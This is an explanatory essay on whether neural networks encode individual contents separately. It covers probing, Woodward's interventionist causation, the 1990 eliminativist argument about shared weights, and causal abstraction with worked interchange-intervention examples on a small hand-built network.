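# When an intervention shows that a neural network encodes a distinct content

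## What it would mean for a network to encode one content separately

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple sums. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those sums, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right. A large language model built this way completes "Paris is in" with "France", and it uses the same set of numbers to get many other facts right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how trained networks work by examining their insides, disagree about whether any one of these facts has its own encoding, as do the philosophers who follow their work. The answer also matters in practice, because an engineer who wants to correct one fact in a model needs to know whether that fact is encoded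 separately.

### Weights, activations and directions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron here is just a place that holds a number. To get that number, the network multiplies the numbers in the layer below by fixed factors, adds up the results, and puts zero in place of any negative total. The first two neurons of the first layer come out as

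h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. The fixed factors, here 1 and −1, are the *weights*, and they stay the same whatever the input. The values of h₁ and h₂ are *activations*, and they change with every input. Inputs of 5 and 3 give activations of 2 and 0, inputs of 3 and 5 give 0 and 2, and any two equal inputs give 0 and 0. The other two neurons in the layer do the same job for x₃ and x₄. Layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers, and the full list of activations in one of them, for one input, is a *hidden state*.

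Four activations fix a point in a four-dimensional space, the *activation space* of that layer. In a language model the space has thousands of dimensions, but the idea is the same. A *direction* is a line in this space, and a weighted sum of the activations measures how far a state lies along it. Directions matter because a network may compute with them rather than with single neurons. The second layer of the small network uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, which equals the distance between x₁ and x₂. The direction halfway between the two neurons' axes gives this distance, which neither neuron gives alone. A *subspace* extends the idea of a direction to several dimensions, with a flat region instead of a line.

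Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token's position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out what one layer does to that list, h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the list and leaves what was already there in the sum. The running total is the *residual stream*. Attention carries information from one token's position to another. The *MLP layer* (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position by itself:

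MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a function such as max(0, ·) that acts on each neuron separately. W₁ usually maps the list to a much larger number of neurons, and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream.

Inside the MLP layer, σ is applied to each neuron separately, so a single neuron is at least a natural place to look for something meaningful. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the neurons' axes, so whatever the network encodes there may lie along any direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks encode variables as directions or flat subspaces. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

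### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *content*, what it is about, from its *vehicle*, the thing that does the representing. A road sign's vehicle is the painted metal, and its content is that there is a bend ahead. In the small network, the pair of activations h₁ and h₂ is a candidate vehicle, and "the first two inputs match" is a candidate content.

The distinction matters because the technical literature uses the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes means a neuron or a direction and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the vehicles that researchers call features.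 Contents may be objects, properties or relations, and Williams and colleagues add that they may be whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They say it is an open question how a network might build a vehicle for a proposition out of vehicles for its parts.

Vehicles also differ in how long they last. A person who is asleep still knows that Paris is in France, though the thought is not passing through their mind. Philosophers call this stored or standing knowledge, and call a thought *occurrent* while it is passing through the mind. A network's activations and weights differ in roughly the same way. The activations last for one run and carry whatever is specific to that input, while the weights persist from run to run. The content "these two inputs match" can only be occurrent, because it is true of one pair of inputs and false of the next. The weights 1 and −1 hold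 only a way of making the comparison. By contrast, if the model has the content "Paris is in France" at all, something in the weights must explain why that content appears whenever the question does.

On one well-known account, which Barez and colleagues trace to Geva and colleagues in 2021, MLP layers work as a kind of memory for such facts. The rows of W₁ act as keys, each responding to some pattern in the residual stream, and the columns of W₂ act as the corresponding values. For example, a neuron that responds to "Paris" could add a vector to the stream that makes "France" a more likely next word. Experimenters can intervene on either activations or weights. They can *steer* a model by adding a vector to its activations, an effect that ends when they stop adding it, or they can edit the weights of an MLP layer, so that every later run uses the edited weights. Most of the experiments in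 the dispute over separate contents change activations.

### Decoding, using and storing apart

Three claims about a content are easy to confuse: that an observer can decode it from the network's activations, that the network uses it, and that the network stores it separately from other contents.

Decoding is the cheapest of these to establish. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation network that accepts English or French. The experimenter feeds the activations of its first hidden layer to the probe, compares the probe's verdict ("French", say) with the true language, adjusts the probe's own weights, and repeats. If the error settles at a low value, the activations carry information about the language. Yetman spells this out as mutual information,

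I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X (here the language) and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y (the activations) is known. With equal numbers of English and French inputs, H(X) is one bit. If the activations settle the matter every time, nothing remains, and they carry the whole bit.

A powerful enough probe may compute the content itself, from a pattern that the network could never use. Researchers therefore keep probes small and run control tasks, which test how well the probe learns randomly assigned labels. If it scores much higher on the real labels, it is probably detecting information that is present in the network. But even a perfect score from the simplest possible probe doesn't show whether the network uses that information, as the small network illustrates.

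A probe that computes h₁ − h₂ always returns x₁ − x₂, so its sign shows which input is larger. The content "the first input is larger" can therefore be decoded from the first layer. Now suppose that the inputs are 5 and 3, and that an experimenter swaps the two activations, turning 2 and 0 into 0 and 2. The sign of the probe's output flips, but every later number in the network stays the same, because the next layer receives only the sum, which is still 2. The information about which input is larger is a by-product of measuring distance with neurons that cannot go below zero. Each neuron can register a difference in only one direction, so the network needs two.

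Something similar may happen in large models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions that probes have recovered, from the residual stream, the correct answers to questions the model answered incorrectly. The correct answer was available in some form but did not determine the output.

To show that a network uses a state, one has to show that the state affects what the network does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that carry information in an accessible format from states that influence what happens downstream. In their example from neuroscience, many parts of a monkey's brain may carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but researchers take area MT to represent that motion in the stricter sense partly because interfering with it changes the animal's judgement. Philosophers have applied the same requirement to claims about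 language models. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a state that tracks whether a sentence is true is not a belief unless the system uses it. Williams and colleagues credit this criticism with leading later experimenters to test their probes' findings by intervention.

One such test, *amnesic probing*, removes the component of the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether behaviour changes. In the small network, this replaces h₁ and h₂ with their average, so 2 and 0 become 1 and 1. The sum is still 2 and the output stays the same, so the test correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on that direction. In a large model, a null result is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may also hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path.

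A network may use a content without storing it separately from others. In the first layer of the small network, one pair of neurons handles x₁ and x₂, another pair handles x₃ and x₄, and no weight feeding the layer serves both comparisons. Large models seldom have such a clean division. Their neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and according to one leading hypothesis, models encode many more features than their activation spaces have dimensions. If "separately" means "in a different place", few contents in a language model are likely to qualify. It could also mean that one can change or remove the content while leaving the rest as they were. Two contents might be separate in this weaker sense while sharing every neuron and every weight. Much of the dispute is about whether this weaker separateness is real, and whether it is enough for a content to count as separately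 encoded.

### Causes as things one can intervene on

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, has developed a theory of causation that suits this kind of question. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses a barometer as an example. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings on storms, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. Moving the needle by hand, without regard to the actual pressure, does not affect the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with X for the reading and Y for the storm, the probability of a storm when we *see* the needle at x, P(Y | X = x), differs from P(Y), while the probability when we *set* it there, P(Y | do(X = x)), equals P(Y).

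The probe in the small network decoded the sign of h₁ − h₂, which tracks the network's output only because the two inputs determine both. Swapping the two activations reversed the sign but left the output unchanged. A different intervention does affect the output. If the experimenter sets both h₁ and h₂ to zero while the inputs are 5 and 3, the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have computed had the first two inputs matched. This is evidence that the pair serves as a vehicle for "the first two inputs match", and decoding alone could not have provided it.

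An interference with X counts as an intervention in Woodward's sense only if it takes complete control of X, cutting X off from its usual causes. It also must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a pill breaks this condition if they recover because they were given a pill, while the drug in it does nothing. The interference must not be caused by something that affects Y by another route, and it must not change Y's other causes.

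Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of intervention. Baker and colleagues note that stimulating or silencing brain tissue often affects whole regions at once. In a network, an experimenter can set any activation to any value and let the rest of the program run as usual, and Geiger and colleagues observe that only the amount of computation required limits such access. The theory also seems to fit the word "separately", because it asks for a change to one thing and nothing else. An experimenter can easily overwrite an activation, but to overwrite one content, when the same activations may carry dozens, they must know which part of the state belongs to it and what value to put there. They usually copy the value from a run on another input, a procedure known as an interchange intervention.

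The question is whether a network that keeps many contents in the same weights can encode one of them separately, and what evidence would show that it does. Sceptics say that if every weight serves many items at once, there is no separate item to find. Defenders of the interventionist proposal say that a content has its own encoding if an experimenter can change that content alone, and the change has the effects one would expect from that content. Critics object that a sufficiently unconstrained search for such interventions will succeed in any network, whatever the network encodes. Others accept intervention as the right kind of test but disagree about which further conditions it should meet.

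## The view that shared weights hold no separate contents

The sceptical view is older than language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, which store many items in the same weights, then people have no beliefs. Philosophers call this position *eliminativism* about belief, and usually compare belief to caloric, the fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. Nothing in the theory that replaced it was similar enough to caloric to be identified with it, so physicists concluded that caloric did not exist.

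The conclusion holds only if human memory works this way, and Ramsey and colleagues took no stand on whether it does. They expected some readers to find the conclusion so absurd that they would reject the networks as models of memory instead. The part of their argument that matters for artificial networks is the claim that a network of this kind contains nothing that could be an individual belief. If that claim is right, it is hard to see how a language model could have a separate encoding of "Paris is in France".

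### What an individual belief would have to be

On their account, common sense takes beliefs to have three properties. The first is *functional discreteness*, which means that a person can gain or lose a single belief, and that one belief can be active while another is not. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are also *semantically interpretable*. Each is about something, and psychological generalisations depend on what it is about. One such generalisation is that people who see a dog nearby come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Finally, beliefs have a *causal role* in producing other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

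Their example is Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief alone, or both together, could have led him to this conclusion. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which of these happened, even if Clouseau has held both beliefs for years.

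Older computer models of memory store propositions separately. In a *semantic network*, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, each proposition has its own node. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others, and can check whether a particular search reached it.

### Sixteen propositions in one small network

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to classify sentences as true or false. It has 16 input units (neurons), four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encode the subject of the sentence and the other eight encode the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. Ten of the sixteen training sentences are true, such as "Fish have gills", and six are false, such as "Fish have fleas". They trained the network with backpropagation, which adjusts each weight according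 to how much it contributed to the error, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither sentence was in the training set.

The network has in some sense stored the fact that dogs have fur, but it is hard to say where. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the first two inputs are on for every sentence. The eight weights leading out of them contribute to every answer, as do the four weights between the hidden units and the output. Each answer depends on many weights, and because no input is on for just one of the sixteen sentences, each of those weights contributes to several answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a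 causal role in an answer.

They then trained Network B the same way, adding a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one more node. They report that the differences between Networks A and B are many and widespread, and do not correspond to the extra proposition.

They also argue from the comparison that one could keep training networks on slightly longer or shorter lists, and each would store "Dogs have fur" in its own way. Described in terms of units and weights, these networks would have nothing in common that could support a general law. In common-sense psychology, however, the people who believe that dogs have fur form a real psychological kind. This second argument is about what many networks share, so a successful intervention on a single network would not answer it.

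"Fish have eggs" is an unlucky choice of example, though. Its code, 11110000 11001000, turns on the ninth and tenth inputs, which are off for all the other sentences. Because an input of zero adds nothing to any sum, the eight weights leading out of these two inputs affect the answer to "Fish have eggs" and to no other sentence on the list. Someone could reverse that one answer by changing only those weights. This is an accident of the coding, since none of the original sixteen sentences has an input that it alone turns on. The same edit would probably also change the network's answer to "Dogs have eggs", which is not on the list. Still, Ramsey and colleagues' claim that questions about the added proposition are "quite senseless" is too strong for their own Network B.

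### From shared weights to no separate items

Ramsey and colleagues mostly describe the storage in these networks as *distributed*, meaning that each item is spread over many units and weights. Their argument also requires different items to share the same weights. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence without changing the rest of the text. Network A differs because the same weights serve many sentences. The philosopher Tim van Gelder calls two items *superposed* if the same resources represent both, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains. A plainer term is "shared storage".

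The word processor example comes from their own discussion, where a critic uses it to suggest that trained networks might also have a discrete code that nobody can see by looking at the weights. They reply that they have no argument that such a code is impossible, and they grant that its discovery would seriously undermine their case. But they think the critic has to show that such a code is likely, and in 1990 nobody had. This concession made the question one that later experiments could answer, because the sceptics had agreed in advance that erasing one proposition from a network while leaving the others would count against them.

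Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to the argument's logic rather than its evidence. On her reconstruction, Ramsey and colleagues claim that no discrete, identifiable part of the network represents a single proposition, and infer that the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to cause anything, an assumption they never argue for. She compares the case to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. The gene's chemical structure may well be an arbitrary collection from the standpoint of biochemistry, with no law of its own, but geneticists can still say truly that the gene causes the disease.

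The comparison shows that a cause at one level of description need not be a unit at the level below, but it doesn't show that Network A contains any such causes. Geneticists have evidence for the gene that doesn't depend on finding a discrete biochemical unit, and a defender of separate contents would need similar evidence for "Dogs have fur".

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, traced the mistake to the principle that if the units and connections that encode one item are active, then every item they encode is active too. Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The small network that compares its inputs is another counterexample, at least for activations. The same two neurons carry both the distance between the first two inputs and their order, but only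 the distance affects the output.

The principle is therefore false as a general claim. A sceptic can still make a narrower claim about storage, since neither the distance nor the order stays in the network after the run ends. Sceptics replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their model was really both distributed and discrete. Whether or not that is fair, a hand-picked example shows only that shared storage and discreteness can go together, not how often training produces the combination.

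### Asking what would have happened

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to identify individual beliefs as causes without finding a separate part of the network for each one. A belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Stich illustrates this in *Do True Believers Exist?* with a witness to a car crash who dials 999. She would not have dialled if she had not come to believe that there was a crash, but she would still have dialled if she had lacked the belief that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash was a cause of her call and the belief about cats was not, however "mushy" (Clark's word) the storage may be.

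Stich replies by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose that the train belief led Clouseau to his conclusion and the hotel belief played no part. Without the train belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's counterfactual would then be false even though the train belief was the cause. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined, and Stich thinks they are common because people often have several beliefs that would support the same conclusion. The exchange continued with George Botterill's reply to the original argument in 1994 and Stich and Warfield's answer to Clark and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1995.

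Clark's single counterfactual fails in cases of overdetermination, but an experimenter with finer control could still tell the cases apart by the ordinary method of holding one factor fixed while varying another. The experimenter would keep the hotel belief from coming to mind, as it in fact did not, and then remove the train belief. If Clouseau no longer concludes that the butler is lying, the train belief was what led him to that conclusion. Removing the hotel belief instead, with the train belief left in place, should not change his conclusion.

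But the experimenter needs to be able to block one belief while leaving the other free to act, which again amounts to functional discreteness. This is easy to imagine for Clouseau, but it is unclear what it would mean to block "Dogs have fur" in Network A while the network judges another sentence. Clark hoped to establish individual causes without separable items, but his test seems to need them in the hard cases.

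By this time, both sides were using a form of the interventionist criterion. "If she had not had the belief" describes changing one belief while leaving the rest of her mind as it was, which is close to what Woodward means by an intervention. Egan's case for discreteness rests on the possibility of adding or deleting one representation, and the sceptics' word processor meets the criterion because someone could erase one sentence. The debate of the 1990s lacked a procedure for finding the right change in a trained network and a standard for judging the effects of that change. The modern criterion, as Geiger and colleagues formulate it, supplies a standard by comparing interventions on the network with interventions on an algorithm.

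Beliefs rarely come or go strictly one at a time, as Egan points out, and this complicates any such test. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. An intervention that removed only the first belief would be suspicious. A reasonable test has to allow a change to spread to whatever depends on the content, and the experimenter needs some idea in advance of what that includes.

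### A controllable disposition

Even if an experimenter can switch a network's answer about one fact without changing its answers about others, a sceptic does not have to accept that the fact has a separate encoding. The 1990 paper already contains most of the sceptic's reply.

If the intervention changed activations, the sceptic can object that activations are not beliefs. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and some critics had proposed that this pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs are standing states, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but hardly ever think about it. The pattern for "Dogs have fur" exists only while the network is processing that sentence, so an intervention on the pattern changes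 a temporary state rather than a standing one.

A natural reply is that the lasting belief is the network's *disposition* to produce that pattern when the sentence comes in. A dry sugar cube likewise has a disposition to dissolve in water. Ramsey and colleagues accept that networks have such lasting dispositions, but deny that they are separate items that can combine in one inference and be absent from another. In Network A, they say, the disposition behind one answer is functionally inseparable from the disposition behind the next.

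A successful intervention counts against that last claim, since it seems to separate one disposition from the others. But it doesn't show that the disposition comes from a separate stored item. A coat of wax stops a sugar cube from dissolving in water and leaves the cube as white and heavy as before. The wax gives selective control over solubility, but nobody would conclude that the cube contained a small item responsible for dissolving. Similarly, an experimenter who can turn off the answer "France" may have learned only how to block one response of a system that produces all its responses together.

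A sceptic who requires a separate stored item for every belief asks too much, because the classical models would fail that test too. These models store beliefs as sentence-like symbols, but Egan notes that they do not have enough symbols for everything a person believes, and their defenders treat the remaining beliefs as dispositions. The classical models do have a core of stored items that can take part in many different inferences. Evidence of this kind from a network would be harder to explain away. An example would be a single change that altered the network's answer to a question, the conclusions that depend on that answer, and nothing else. Network A could never have provided much of this evidence, because it only judges single sentences. Even its correct answer on "Cats have legs" is little help. One could retrain the network without "Dogs have legs" and see whether the answer changed,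 but that would test the influence of a training example, and retraining might change every weight.

Some philosophers would accept the dispositional reading and still hold that beliefs exist. In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, Van Gelder draws a different conclusion from the 1990 argument. He holds that if the best networks contain no discrete inner beliefs, we should conclude that beliefs were never inner items. He cites Gilbert Ryle, who took beliefs to be dispositions to behave, and Daniel Dennett, who takes them to be abstract states that an observer attributes to a whole system in order to predict it. On such a view, a language model might believe that Paris is in France without having a vehicle for that particular content. Botterill and Moore oppose the dispositional view in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), where they argue against identifying a belief with the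 typical pattern of dispositions that goes with it.

Ramsey later became stricter about what counts as a representation. According to *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau 2011), a review of Ramsey's 2007 book, Ramsey accepts the structured representations of the computational theory of mind but regards many of the other things that cognitive scientists call representations as closer to receptors or causal go-betweens. A causal go-between can still respond perfectly to intervention, so a sceptic who adopts Ramsey's standard could accept every result of a successful experiment, including its precision, and still hold that the experimenter had found a switch for one of the network's dispositions rather than a stored content.

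## The view that a content is encoded when an intervention can target it

Geiger and colleagues propose that part of a network encodes a variable of a simple algorithm if changing that part always has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. *Causal abstraction* is the relation between an algorithm and a network whose interventions match in this way.

### The algorithm as a causal model

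The running example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A pair of diamonds is like a pair of smiling faces. A diamond beside a square is like a smile beside a frown, because neither pair matches. But a pair of diamonds is not like a smile beside a frown. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this *hierarchical equality task*, while pigeons so far have not. An obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

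To state the method as a causal model, one lists its variables and gives each a *mechanism*, a rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. Let A₁ to A₄ stand for the four objects, each with the value 0 or 1. The other mechanisms are

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

With inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so B₁ and B₂ are 1 and the answer C is 1. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If someone fixes B₁ at 0, it no longer depends on A₁ and A₂, which still match. B₂ stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on B₁, and C changes to 0.

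A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its neurons, and their mechanisms are the weighted sums. Whether the network carries out the algorithm therefore depends on how the network's large causal model relates to the algorithm's small one.

### Two routes to the same result

The comparison needs two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Write L for the network (the low-level model), H for the algorithm (the high-level model) and i for an intervention on the network. The condition is

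τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the resulting state. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention, performs it on the algorithm, and lets the algorithm run. Both routes must end in the same state for every intervention that ω translates. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition, called *exact transformation*, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017).

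Some low-level interventions need no high-level counterpart. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a low-level model of 99 voters and a high-level model that contains only the vote totals of three groups. Fixing one person's vote doesn't fix any group's total, so ω, which maps low-level interventions to high-level ones, is undefined for that intervention.

Beckers and Halpern also show that the condition is too weak by itself. Suppose two models each contain the variables X₁ and X₂, but X₂ copies X₁ in the first model and the two are unconnected in the second. Suppose also that the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If the intervention map ω pairs these interventions up, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. Beckers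 and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ, so that nobody can choose an intervention map that hides the difference.

Their strictest notion, *constructive abstraction*, also requires that the low-level variables fall into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, though some variables may be left over. Each group has its own rule for turning its values into a value of its high-level variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as a central and perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and most tests on neural networks start from it.

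### A swap in the hand-built network

The small network with four inputs was built to carry out the puzzle's algorithm. Neurons h₁ and h₂ form the group for B₁, and h₃ and h₄ the group for B₂. The output y is the group for C, and the second hidden layer belongs to none of these groups. B₁ counts as 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and C counts as 1 when y is zero.

Write d₁ for h₁ + h₂, the distance between the first two inputs, and d₂ for h₃ + h₄, the distance between the other two. The rest of the network computes

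g₁ = max(0, d₁ − d₂)
g₂ = max(0, d₂ − d₁)
g₃ = d₁
g₄ = d₂
y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The sum g₁ + g₂ is the gap between the two distances, and the last two terms subtract almost the whole of both distances from it. With inputs of 0 and 1 there are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | g₁ + g₂ | Amount subtracted | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
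| differs | matches | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | not alike |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | not alike |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | alike |

Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. With those weights, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would get that case wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the network whose output formula subtracts the two terms, so the intended value is evidently −0.99.

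An *interchange intervention* runs a network on a *base* input but replaces some of its activations with those from a run on a *source* input. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the base, all four neurons in the first layer are at 0, y is 0, and the answer is "alike". On the source, the first layer is 1, 0, 0, 0. The experimenter runs the base again, but overwrites only h₁ and h₂ with the source's values of 1 and 0. The second layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, y becomes 0.01, and the answer flips to "not alike". The algorithm predicts the same flip, because B₁ takes the source's value of 0, B₂ keeps the base's value of 1, and C goes from 1 to 0.

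This swap is weak evidence that the network keeps the two comparisons separate. The second pair matches in both inputs, so the first layer after the swap is identical to the source's first layer, and copying all four neurons would have had the same effect. A better base is (1, 1, 0, 1). The base and the source then each contain one pair that differs, and the network answers "not alike" to both. After the swap, the first layer is 1, 0, 0, 1, y is 0, and the answer is "alike", which the network did not give in either original run. The algorithm also predicts "alike", because B₁, taken from the source, and B₂, taken from the base, are both 0.

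Every possible swap of either pair leaves the first layer in one of the four cases in the table, so the table shows that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network. For the larger version, which takes three shapes as inputs, Geiger and colleagues wrote code to check the swaps. That version's 81 inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources.

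An experimenter must insert values that the network reaches on some input. Suppose someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, as amnesic probing did in the earlier example with inputs of 5 and 3. The first pair matches by the rule for B₁, because the two activations are equal. But the next layer adds them to get a distance of 2, so the network behaves as if the pair differs. The abstraction would fail if such states counted. They never occur in an ordinary run, because at least one of the two neurons is always at zero, and Geiger and colleagues limit constructive abstraction to values that do occur. Interchange interventions stay within this limit at each group of neurons because they copy every value from a real run, but they can still combine values that no single input produces together.

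### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so experimenters usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. It is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, G ← s) = H(b, X ← s)]

The sum runs over n swaps, each with a base b and a source s. N(b, G ← s) is the network's answer to b after the experimenter copies in the values that the group of neurons G had in the run on s. H(b, X ← s) is the algorithm's answer to b after the experimenter sets variable X to the value it had in the run on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. In the general definition, experimenters can also weight some swaps more than others.

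The misprinted network gives the wrong output only when both pairs differ. If one draws bases and sources at random from the sixteen possible inputs and swaps the first pair, this happens a quarter of the time, so the IIA is 75%. The network is perfectly carrying out a different algorithm, which reports whether both pairs match and for which the IIA is 100%, rather than carrying out the original algorithm imperfectly. Yet in both versions of the network, h₁ and h₂ encode whether the first pair matches. A low score therefore counts against the algorithm as a whole, and the experimenter still has to find out which part of it is wrong.

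IIA is also an average, so a high IIA can hide a few interventions for which the algorithm is badly wrong. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had proposed a stricter measure in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), based on the largest discrepancy that any intervention produces. IIA depends on the choice of swaps too. If the base and the source are always the same input, copying changes nothing, and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

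### From causal models to trained networks

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies constructive abstraction, from the theory of causal models, to trained language models. It introduces the idea with a hypothetical network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then adding the third to the result. If some place in the network encodes the intermediate sum, copying the activations there from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Those activations might also be correlated with the third number, but if every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, the place doesn't causally represent the third number.

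Their actual experiment used pairs of English sentences built from templates, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task was to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A known algorithm solves it by working out how each phrase in one sentence relates to the matching phrase in the other, then combining these relations step by step. On a hard test, a model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%.

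For each phrase in the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues looked for a place in the network that encoded the relation between the two matching phrases. They took 1,000 sentence pairs and ran all one million combinations of base and source at each candidate place. They then searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer, counting a set only if at least one swap in it was supposed to change the answer. For almost every phrase, BERT had a set covering a significant share of the examples, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller.

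In the same network, probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at nearly every place the researchers examined, whereas swaps worked at only a few, and best at one in BERT's fourth layer. This is good evidence that swaps discriminate better than decoding, but weaker evidence that BERT uses the algorithm, because the researchers selected both the place and the set of examples by their results. The algorithm describes BERT on the selected examples, and how BERT handles the others is unknown.

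Constructive abstraction also has a serious limitation for shared storage, because it needs groups of neurons that do not overlap. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, an object's kinetic energy is ½mv² and its potential energy is 9.81mh, so both depend on the mass m. Changing only the mass usually shifts both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and the height, so it does not correspond to any single intervention on the energies. The same problem arises when one neuron serves several variables.

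Geiger and colleagues (2025) handle overlap by broadening the notion of an intervention. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. They also allow interventions that modify the mechanism's output. For example, if a variable holds the number 472, an intervention might set the tens digit to 0 and leave the other digits unchanged, which gives 402. An experimenter can therefore control each digit separately even though a single variable holds them all.

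On this view, interventions on different digits must give the same result in either order, and when two interventions target the same digit, the later one must override the earlier. Flipping a digit between 0 and 1, for instance, does not count as setting a variable, because doing it twice restores the original value instead of leaving the result of the last change.

An invertible function, or *alignment map*, can recode a network's activations so that each new coordinate behaves like one of the digits. The experimenter swaps one coordinate and converts the result back into ordinary activations. Geiger and colleagues needed to recode the activations of a network they trained on the hierarchical equality task because no group of neurons matched B₁ or B₂. Distributed alignment search used examples to learn a rotation of the hidden layer that gave directions matching B₁ and B₂.

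### Why causal role might settle content

So far this is a method for comparing causal models. The philosophical claim is that a network carries out an algorithm if and only if the two match well, and that the network's states get their contents from this match.

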